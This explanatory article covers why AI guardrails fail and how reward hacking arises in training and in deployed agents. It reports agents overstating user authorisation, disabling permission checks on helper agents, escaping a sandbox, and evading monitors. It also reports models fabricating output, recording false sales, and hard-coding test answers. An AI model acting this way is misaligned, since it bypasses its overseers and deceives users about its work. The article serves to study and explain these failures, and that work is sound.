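# Why more capable AI models can get around their guardrails, and who should be able to stop them

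## What guardrails are and what it means to get around them

A guardrail is any measure meant to keep an AI model's behaviour within limits. Developers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train the model to decline some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, give it written instructions, and restrict what it can access. None of these measures works every time. Users have persuaded chatbots to give forbidden answers since chatbots were first released to the public. In 2026, models working as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, broke into the computers of outside organisations.

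### How a language model is built

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected numerical units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly, and nobody writes them by hand. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it text from the internet, and may remove material on dangerous subjects. In the next stage, pre-training, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts what follows. The training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. Pre-training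 takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of chemistry, because all of these help with prediction, but it has no consistent tendency to answer questions or to decline them.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many actions and those that score well become more likely. People can provide the scores. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, hires crowd workers to choose between answers and attack the model to find weak spots. Some developers also use a second AI model for part of the judging. For other tasks, such as doing a sum or writing a program that must pass tests, a computer can check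 the result directly, so no human needs to read the answers. Training on such tasks has become an important source of progress in mathematics and programming.

To say that a model "learned to get around the check" means that training made it more likely to do so. Suppose a model writes fifty solutions to one programming problem and twelve pass the tests. The training procedure shifts the weights so that whatever the model did in those twelve becomes more likely next time. If two of the twelve passed by a trick, such as writing the expected answers straight into the program, the trick becomes more likely too, because the update is based only on the score, not the reason for it. This is how reward hacking starts, and it doesn't imply malice or a wish to be free. Whether training can also give a model something that deserves to be called a goal is a separate question, and we can explain a loophole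 without answering it.

### Where each guardrail goes in

Trained refusals come from post-training, in which developers reward the model for declining certain requests. In adversarial training, they also construct attacks and train the model to withstand them. Some companies publish the behaviour they are aiming for, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from the developers who build products on its models, and from users. Developers and users cannot override a small set of hard rules, but they can change a larger set of defaults by asking for something else. For example, a hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb. The default is against abuse, but a user who asks the chatbot to insult them in jest should generally get what they asked for.

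OpenAI writes this document mainly for human readers. The model has a tendency, spread through its weights, to behave roughly as the document describes, but it contains no list of forbidden topics.

Written instructions are added later, when someone uses the model. The company running a chatbot puts a block of text, called the system prompt, before the conversation. The prompt is quick and easy to change, and it can make a real difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety document that accompanied their release in June, reports that the new model had become worse in some respects at conversations about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt on the company's website largely fixed the problem, and Anthropic deferred a fix in training to later models. But because an instruction is only more text, it works only to the extent that post-training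 has made the model inclined to follow it.

A safety filter is a separate, usually smaller model that checks the main model's requests or answers and blocks some of them. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and for work on building rival frontier models.

Restrictions on access limit what the model can touch, or who can use it. A sandbox is a closed computing environment from which an agent cannot, for example, reach the internet or change files elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic also restricts access by customer. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. The public gets Fable 5.1, whose extra safeguards block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity; vetted individuals and organisations can get Mythos 5.1,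 with some of those safeguards relaxed. A "helpful-only" version with no safeguards also exists during training. Most guardrails therefore limit what a given customer can get out of a model without changing what the model is able to do.

Two methods do target the ability itself. One removes dangerous material from the training data, and the other, "unlearning", trains the model further with the aim of suppressing particular knowledge. Bengio and colleagues consider removing data promising, especially for whole fields of knowledge, though sorting such huge datasets is expensive and error-prone. They find current unlearning methods fragile. Companies instead combine several imperfect safeguards, an approach usually called defence in depth. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concedes that the model's own behaviour cannot address every risk.

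### A question and a task, layer by layer

When a student asks a chatbot how an influenza virus gets into a cell, a filter may check the question before it reaches the model. The model receives the question along with the company's instructions, called the system prompt. The model has also been trained to refuse some requests, so it should plainly explain a question from a school textbook but refuse to help make a virus more dangerous. A filter may also check the answer before the student sees it. Some companies also monitor accounts over a longer period and close those that show signs of misuse.

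Most of the time the student notices none of this. When a filter on Fable 5 fires, the system hands the request to a less capable model, at launch Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic put the share of sessions with no handover at more than 95%, in a passage that appears in Interconnects' newsletter commentary *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The filters still caught many harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut biology handovers by about 85% in testing, with some of the largest improvements for everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. A filter can therefore inconvenience users even when nobody is attacking it, and the company has to choose how much inconvenience to impose on them.

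Now suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a program's tests are failing and fix the program. The instructions and trained refusals still apply, and the model should decline a plainly malicious job at the outset. The agent then works in a loop, reading a file, running a command, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. Each command is an action on a real computer, so a guardrail can be applied at every turn of the loop.

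Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running each command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people grew tired of clicking "approve" and stopped paying close attention. They could instead put the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but needs setting up for each new capability, or turn off the permission prompts, which is unsafe in most situations. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a middle option, described in its *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive ones such as mass deletion of files. The documentation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, gives three more grounds for blocking an action: it goes beyond the scope of the task, it targets machines the classifier does not recognise as trusted, or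 it seems to come from hostile text the agent has read.

By August auto mode had become the default on several paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that it led to fewer harmful actions than asking the user each time. Anthropic based the comparison on sessions its own safety systems had flagged and used a model to grade the harm, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. It does fit the expectation that people who are tired of approval prompts will approve actions without checking them carefully.

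Agents that use a web browser have similar layers of guardrails. OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card* describes an agent called Operator, which is trained to refuse the riskiest tasks and asks for confirmation before a transaction. The user must watch while the agent is on an email site, and a monitor pauses the work if something on the screen looks suspicious. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* describes a later product whose command line has only limited network access.

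When a chatbot declines the student's question, the exchange is usually over unless the student tries again, but the programmer's agent still has a task to finish after it is blocked. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, Claude Code redirects the agent after a block and asks the user to decide only if the agent keeps getting blocked. The agent is supposed to look for another way to do the task, which is usually what the programmer wants.

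### Three meanings of "getting around"

People use the phrase for three different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One way around guardrails is a jailbreak, in which a person, or a program they run, finds a prompt that gets past the model's refusals or filters. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other contributors. Prompt injection is similar, but the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document for someone else's agent to read.

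A model can exploit a loophole in training without any attacker. The developer sets a task and a score, and some of the model's attempts earn the score without doing the task. This happens because the specification, which is what the designers wrote down or measured, doesn't fully capture what they meant. Reinforcement then makes the model more likely to use the loophole again.

A deployed agent can also overstep a limit during legitimate work, without anyone attacking it or asking it to break a rule, because the limit gets in the way of its task. Anthropic found cases of this when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. The model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rarely it launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. Together these cases made up fewer than one in ten thousand of the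 monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that they served the user's task and no independent goal. However, the count includes only what the monitoring could recognise, and Anthropic also ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It treats that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A company can make progress on one of these problems and little on another. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, but it was also the model that worked around the permission checks. Arguments about why refusals fail and what filters can catch are about jailbreaks. Arguments about badly chosen scores are mainly about training, but they also apply to deployed agents, because models keep habits they learned in training. The old worry that an AI system might resist being switched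 off is about the most serious form of overstepping. Legal powers to halt a model matter for all three problems, since each may lead to the same damage.

### "Cannot", "was told not to", "does not want to"

A model may stay within a limit for different reasons. It *cannot* delete a company's database if it lacks the skill or has no connection to the database. It *was told not to* if the system prompt or the user forbids it. It *does not want to* if training has left it with a steady tendency to avoid such actions, even where nobody has mentioned them. "Want" here describes what the model tends to do across situations and does not imply anything about whether the model has experiences.

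These three guardrails can look identical from outside, since the database stays intact under all of them until one fails. A guardrail that relies on the model being unable to do something fails when the model becomes more skilled or when somebody has set up the sandbox badly. One that relies on an instruction fails when the instruction is vague or conflicts with finishing the task. One that relies on the model not wanting to do something fails when that tendency is narrower than the developer believed. OpenAI acknowledges this last danger, saying that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in situations unlike the ones it trained on.

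When a filter stops Fable 5.1 from helping with risky biology, the product cannot help, even though the model could have. Anyone who obtained the weights would have the model without the filter.

Bengio and colleagues define capability as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. The capability that matters most for guardrails is skill at reaching goals across many kinds of task, including by unusual routes. This skill is uneven, since models that do well on hard exams still fail at some simple jobs, but it has grown quickly. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

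Customers pay for AI agents in large part because they find unusual ways to finish a task. An agent that finds a library missing and writes a substitute saves its user an afternoon of work. During an outside test, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in its sandbox and used it to read files it was not supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. Anthropic also sells a service that uses the same model to find flaws in software. The same skill can get a model past a fault it should work around or a limit it should respect, so the model has to get that distinction from its training or its instructions.

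## Why rules leave gaps and how training finds them

A specification, whether a written instruction or a training score, nearly always leaves out part of what the developer means. For example, an order not to delete any files does not rule out emptying them. A colleague would fill in the rest from common sense, but a training program can use only the score.

### The boat that never finished the race

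In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

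The points were a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true goal during training. Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers call it reward hacking when training rewards this behavior and so reinforces it.

Designers use such scores because smaller rewards along the way make learning easier. An untrained agent steers more or less at random and would hardly ever finish a race, so it would learn almost nothing from a reward for finishing alone. But the extra rewards can change which strategy is best, a risk that DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, illustrated with the boat. The agent could earn more points by circling in the lagoon than by racing.

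Human players probably did score more points when they raced well, because they were trying to win the race. That correlation broke once an AI player pursued the points alone. Proxies often work well, as OpenAI also observes, and a designer may see no sign of trouble until training produces behaviour that nobody considered when choosing the score.

### Closing one gap at a time

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that obvious repairs, such as removing the targets from the lagoon, tend to fail in a predictable way, which he named the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a system ranks its options by score and option X comes out on top. If the designers add a penalty for X, the other options keep their order, so the system moves to the next one down. That option is likely to resemble X, because whatever gave X its high score will usually give similar options a high score too.

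*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an imaginary case in which programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to a new, unlisted drug, then to paying humans to hand out the heroin, then to an advertising campaign. After each patch the AI behaves well again, and the programmers have reason to think they have solved the problem. When it next becomes more capable, it finds new options, some of which the latest penalty narrowly fails to cover.

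The argument applies only under three conditions. First, the system must pick actions for their results, so that a different action with the same result will serve as well. Second, the setting must be too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check that none of the other eight works almost like it, but nobody can do that with every chemical or every computer command. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess programmers can define checkmate exactly, so their program never needs an endless series of patches to tell good positions from bad.

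Businesses behave similarly when a government outlaws a profitable practice and they move to a version that is barely legal. One commenter on the Arbital entry accepted the reasoning but doubted its importance, arguing that any design that maximises an explicit goal and then adds penalties looks hopeless for many other reasons too, so sensible developers would build something else. Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems would probably end up searching for the highest-scoring option in some form, whatever their designers called them. Today's language models fall between these positions, because nobody writes a goal into them but much of their training pushes up a score.

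In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems and scored the programs with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. A complete set of tests, not used in training, showed whether the programs really worked. Once a model was using loopholes in about 40% of its attempts, the researchers made copies of it and continued training each copy with two of the three loopholes closed. Sixty steps later, the copies were using the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of attempts. Loophole use was already rising before the researchers closed any loopholes, so closing them did not cause the increase, but it did little to prevent it. Because the researchers had left all three loopholes in the tests on purpose, the experiment shows that a model can move to a loophole that remains open, but not that it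 can invent a new one.

Yudkowsky concluded that designers should list the strategies they approve and restrict the system to those. A list of forbidden strategies has to grow every time the system finds a new one. But a list of approved strategies also rules out useful strategies that nobody foresaw.

### When is a proxy safe?

A designer might hope to avoid all this by choosing a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. Their mathematics deals with policies. A policy is a complete rule for behaviour, giving the probability of each action in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) for the same thing under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies π and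 π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is *unhackable*, and a designer can raise the proxy reward as far as possible without lowering the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, with nothing in between. Any plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which is enough to make up for leaving the kitchen dirty. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning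 the other two rooms but is worth 1 point less to the owner.

Even the safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, at 0.5 against 0.4, but the owner would much prefer the second, which is worth 1.4 against 0.5.

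This is an instance of a general theorem. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions with probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant, giving every policy the same value, or both rank all policies in exactly the same order. A proxy that is really simpler than the true goal, but still distinguishes good behaviour from bad, is therefore always hackable.

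The proof is easiest to follow for policies that may toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose the true reward and the proxy never conflict and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A weighted coin can mix these two policies, and as the weight moves towards the best one, both rewards rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy therefore earns the same true reward as one of these mixtures and the same proxy reward as one of them. If those were different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which is a conflict. They must therefore be the same mixture, and since this holds for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

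The theorem assumes a world with finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It also assumes a continuous range of policies, so that every small adjustment of the probabilities is allowed. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered, because that set still contains such a range. But if only a finite list of policies is allowed, a safe proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, though it may be hard to find.

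The theorem establishes that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never find it. The definition also counts conflicts that nobody needs to worry about, such as a policy that solves climate change but scores badly at washing dishes. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition based on some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A good proxy correlates with the true reward when people drive normally, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than normal driving would. This definition fits the boat example well, since ordinary players at least finish the race.

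### Try, score, reinforce

Whether training finds a gap depends on how it searches. Reinforcement learning repeatedly has the model try a task, scores the attempts, and reinforces those that scored above average. Some randomness makes the attempts differ, but training can reinforce only what the model has already tried.

Training can therefore reinforce a loophole only after an attempt finds it by chance. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of finding it, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a loophole with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, 10,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of finding it. If the chance per attempt is 1 in 1,000, the same number of attempts has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. A million attempts would find the rarer loophole about 100 times on average, while a human tester who makes 1,000 attempts has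 about a 90% chance of missing it.

Reinforcement then makes the rare behaviour common. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of training doubles the odds that the model uses the loophole instead of doing honest work. If those odds start at 1 in 10,000, the loophole becomes the more likely choice after fourteen rounds. It would appear in under 1% of attempts until the seventh round, which would make it very hard to notice, and then become common quickly.

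Experiments with language models fit this account. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained in deliberately flawed environments. In some, the models found an exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and used it more and more. In others, the flawed score favoured cheating from the start, so the models didn't have to find an exploit by chance. Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning also support it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) set identical tasks for two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The exploit rate was 13.9% for R1-Zero, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and 0.6% for the other model, which had not, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that treats the comparison as suggestive because it covers only one family of models. *Countdown-Code* (2026)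 trained a small model on number puzzles and tested it on separate programming problems. Its hacking rate on the programming problems was 3% before reinforcement learning and 17% after, so at least part of the habit carried over to tasks outside the training.

A model can also search for loopholes while it works, with no change to its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word games in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find a planted way to cheat, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

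The same process produces results that people admire. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, presenting successes alongside loopholes. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. It helped win the game, and human players have since learned from it. Go has exact rules and an exact definition of winning, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When a task is specified more loosely, an equally strange solution may be a discovery or a cheat, and people can't tell which from the score.

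### When honest work pays better

Finding a loophole is not enough for training to favour it. It also has to score better on average than honest work. Suppose honest work succeeds 30% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, so that it is worth 0.3 points per attempt. A loophole earns 1 point with probability 0.9 if it goes unnoticed, and costs 1 point if a check catches it. If checks catch a share *c* of the attempts, the loophole is worth

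0.9 × (1 − *c*) − *c* = 0.9 − 1.9*c*.

Honest work scores better on average when 0.9 − 1.9*c* is less than 0.3, which means that checks must catch about 32% of attempts. If the model improves at the task so that honest work succeeds 85% of the time, checks need to catch only about 3%. Above 90%, honest work scores better even with no checks. Training favours whatever has scored better on average, so the model doesn't have to do this calculation.

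On these numbers, capability makes the problem smaller, because a competent model gains less from a loophole. But a more capable model may also be better at finding and using loopholes. If the loophole succeeds 99% of the time instead of 90%, the necessary catch rate rises from 3% to 7%. The model may also find a loophole in a thousand attempts instead of ten thousand, and its tricks may be harder for checks to recognise, so the actual catch rate may fall as the necessary one rises. Developers also tend to give better models harder tasks. If the honest success rate on those tasks is back at 30%, checks have to catch 35% of loophole attempts, slightly more than at the beginning.

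*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) observed something close to this during training on programming problems. In roughly the first ten steps, the models tried to tamper with the tests, mostly without success. They then tried honest solutions for about fifteen steps, but many of the problems were too hard for them and the rewards stayed low, so they returned to tampering, this time successfully. One of IBM Research's experiments shows the effect of checking. Models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were rare, they learned to claim success whether or not their answers were correct.

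Evidence on which effect is stronger is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on long tasks and found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never reached zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less but did not stop. Two influential 2022 studies of much weaker systems had more worrying results.

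### Quality that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as training pushes a proxy score higher. Developers commonly get this score from a *reward model*, which they train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They could then raise the proxy score and check the gold score at every point.

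They raised it in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the model's weights alone: the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To put both on one scale, the researchers measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With *d* as its square root, the gold score R followed these formulas:

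Best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α sets how much true quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

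Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to successfully predict the results for up to 60,000. Optimisation increased much less than the number of answers did, with *d* rising only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

Gao and colleagues suggest two main causes for the curve. The first is noise. If the proxy score equals true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring answer is chosen partly because of errors in its favor. When the error varies as much as the quality does, about half of the apparent gain is real. This simple kind of noise slows the improvement but can't reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Larger proxy models and more data made the fall gentler.

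These formulas have held up fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the one for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. True reward doesn't always fall, however. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial worlds, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain the fall by treating all possible behaviours as a solid with flat faces, and training as movement through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Early on, that direction usually raises the true reward as well. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and on some faces the direction that raises the proxy lowers the true reward.

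Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. The gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that training is allowed to use. The square root comes from a familiar fact about chance. The best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average, and picking the best of *n* uses up a divergence of roughly log *n*. The other term in the formula reflects the fact that comparisons carry only so much information about which answers are good. Once K passes log M, more optimisation brings no further real gain and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter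 model in place of the humans. It also implies that data is an expensive remedy: going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

### Abrupt shifts in more capable agents

The curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments are smooth, so a developer who could measure true quality would see the decline coming. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases with much less warning in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and an Atari game. Some proxies gave a consideration too little weight, some replaced it with a different measure, and some measured it in only part of the area that mattered. They then trained agents of different sizes, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

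In one traffic setting, the agent controlled cars that had to join a busy motorway. It was meant to keep the average journey time short, but it was trained on a proxy, high average speed. Smaller models let their cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Models above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and kept them there. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the average journey took much longer because the stopped cars never joined.

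Five of the nine proxies led to lower true rewards, and in four of those the change came suddenly at some level of capability. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing at a particular temperature. A developer extrapolating from the smaller models would not have expected it. In a few settings, they also found that longer training, more precise actions and better information tended to lower the true reward. The other four proxies did not lower it. In the Atari game, for instance, larger models rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better, and their true reward rose as well.

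Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size. They compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and quality peaked at nearly the same distance for both. They warned against extrapolating, since they had tried only two sizes and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. A later experiment by Beigi and colleagues produced results closer to those of Pan and colleagues. After identical training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used the loopholes in 8% of attempts, one with 7 billion in 48% and one with 14 billion in 65%. A likely reason for the difference is that using a programming loophole takes skill, whereas even a weak model can drift towards answers that are too long.

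The 14-billion-parameter model also showed the rise and fall. Its pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. About sixty training steps before the model began using loopholes regularly, it could already explain how one worked when the researchers questioned it about sample programs. Rewarding it on the complete tests cut hacking to 3%, but the model kept its knowledge of the loopholes. When the researchers restored the faulty score, regular hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

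In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined purely by outcomes will tend to bring about a catastrophe. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software of a power grid. If it does nothing, the grid carries on as before, and if it acts at random, it probably won't achieve enough to do serious damage. Only a very competent agent can reach the extreme outcomes that a flawed objective happens to rate highly, and the designer would need to supply an impractical amount of information to rule them all out. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful. The proof assumes that nobody revises the objective and that the agent maximises it completely. Developers revise their scores often,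 and training usually stops well short of the maximum, so the theorem describes a danger that grows with optimisation and doesn't predict what any present model will do.

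## Whether more capable models exploit gaps more often

In theory, more capable models could exploit gaps in their tasks either more or less often. Three studies published in May 2026 measured how often language models do this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### Eight chances to cheat

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its users and developers would not want. They tested leading models, mostly from 2025, in these settings.

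In the data-entry setting, the model has a command line and a set of text files, each describing a small task. One file should contain an article to summarise but is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. The researchers counted a run as gaming if the model made up an answer that passed the check and left no note about the empty file. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the checking program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

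In the sales setting, it is the last day of the quarter and the model's genuine sales fall short of its quota. Its emails include chances to record sales that don't count, such as a colleague's, so a model that reaches the quota must have recorded at least one. In the subtler customer-service setting, the model should give every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measured how much more often it left the link out for an angry customer than for a friendly one.

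One setting tests whether the model, acting as an email assistant, hides a message recommending a rival assistant. Two programming settings, one easy and one hard, include a test that only a wrong output can pass, so no correct program can pass every test. In the last two settings, the model answers multiple-choice questions after reading that a wrong answer or a harmful action will score well.

Every model exploited gaps some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and the two Claude models in the study had the lowest.

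To look for a cause, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model from the first by reinforcement learning on reasoning, which rewards a model for working through a problem in writing and reaching the right answer. The problems were mostly in mathematics and programming. In all four pairs the second model gamed more, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The 32% increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. In the other three pairs, the smallest increase was 56%.

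The average increase was 301% in the data-entry and programming settings and 43% in the other five. The models may have seen similar loopholes while training on programming problems, or ordinary practice at reasoning may have made them more likely to notice loopholes. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the leading models' training. Part of the increase also came from greater skill, since before the extra training some models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat.

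Letting a model reason for longer had a much weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at a high reasoning level than at a low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which longer reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

Two simple remedies partly helped. The first was a prompt that told the model to skip a task it could not solve, or to give up by typing a command. In the data-entry setting, this brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well in the programming settings, and overall it hardly helped with models from companies other than OpenAI and xAI. The second remedy was an explicit ban on the particular trick. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet,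 whose rate was low to begin with. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting, but the ban made only a marginal difference in programming. Outside the laboratory, a developer would not know every trick in advance, and so could rarely write bans this specific.

### Why stronger programmers had smaller gaps

*SpecBench* found smaller gaps in stronger models, but it measures something else. It gives an agent 30 programming projects, ranging from a 1,500-line program that reads a common data format to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. For each project, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests then combine features that the specification already requires. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

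On one database project, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the results and filter them. A hidden test combines all three in one query. One agent's program passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The program handled each feature in separate pieces of code, which did not share the information that a combined query needs.

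This kind of failure isn't cheating, because a weak programmer with honest intentions would leave the same gap. When the researchers read the programs, they found that most gaps came from such failures and that deliberate exploits were rare. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests, so the difference between them came almost entirely from the hidden ones. This is good evidence that stronger models deliver more of what is specified, but much weaker evidence that they are less inclined to cheat. The study also ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is a coarse measure of skill at large software projects.

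The clearest deliberate exploit came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Codex wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the table because its visible score was higher. Selecting attempts by score was therefore enough to favour the exploit, without any training.

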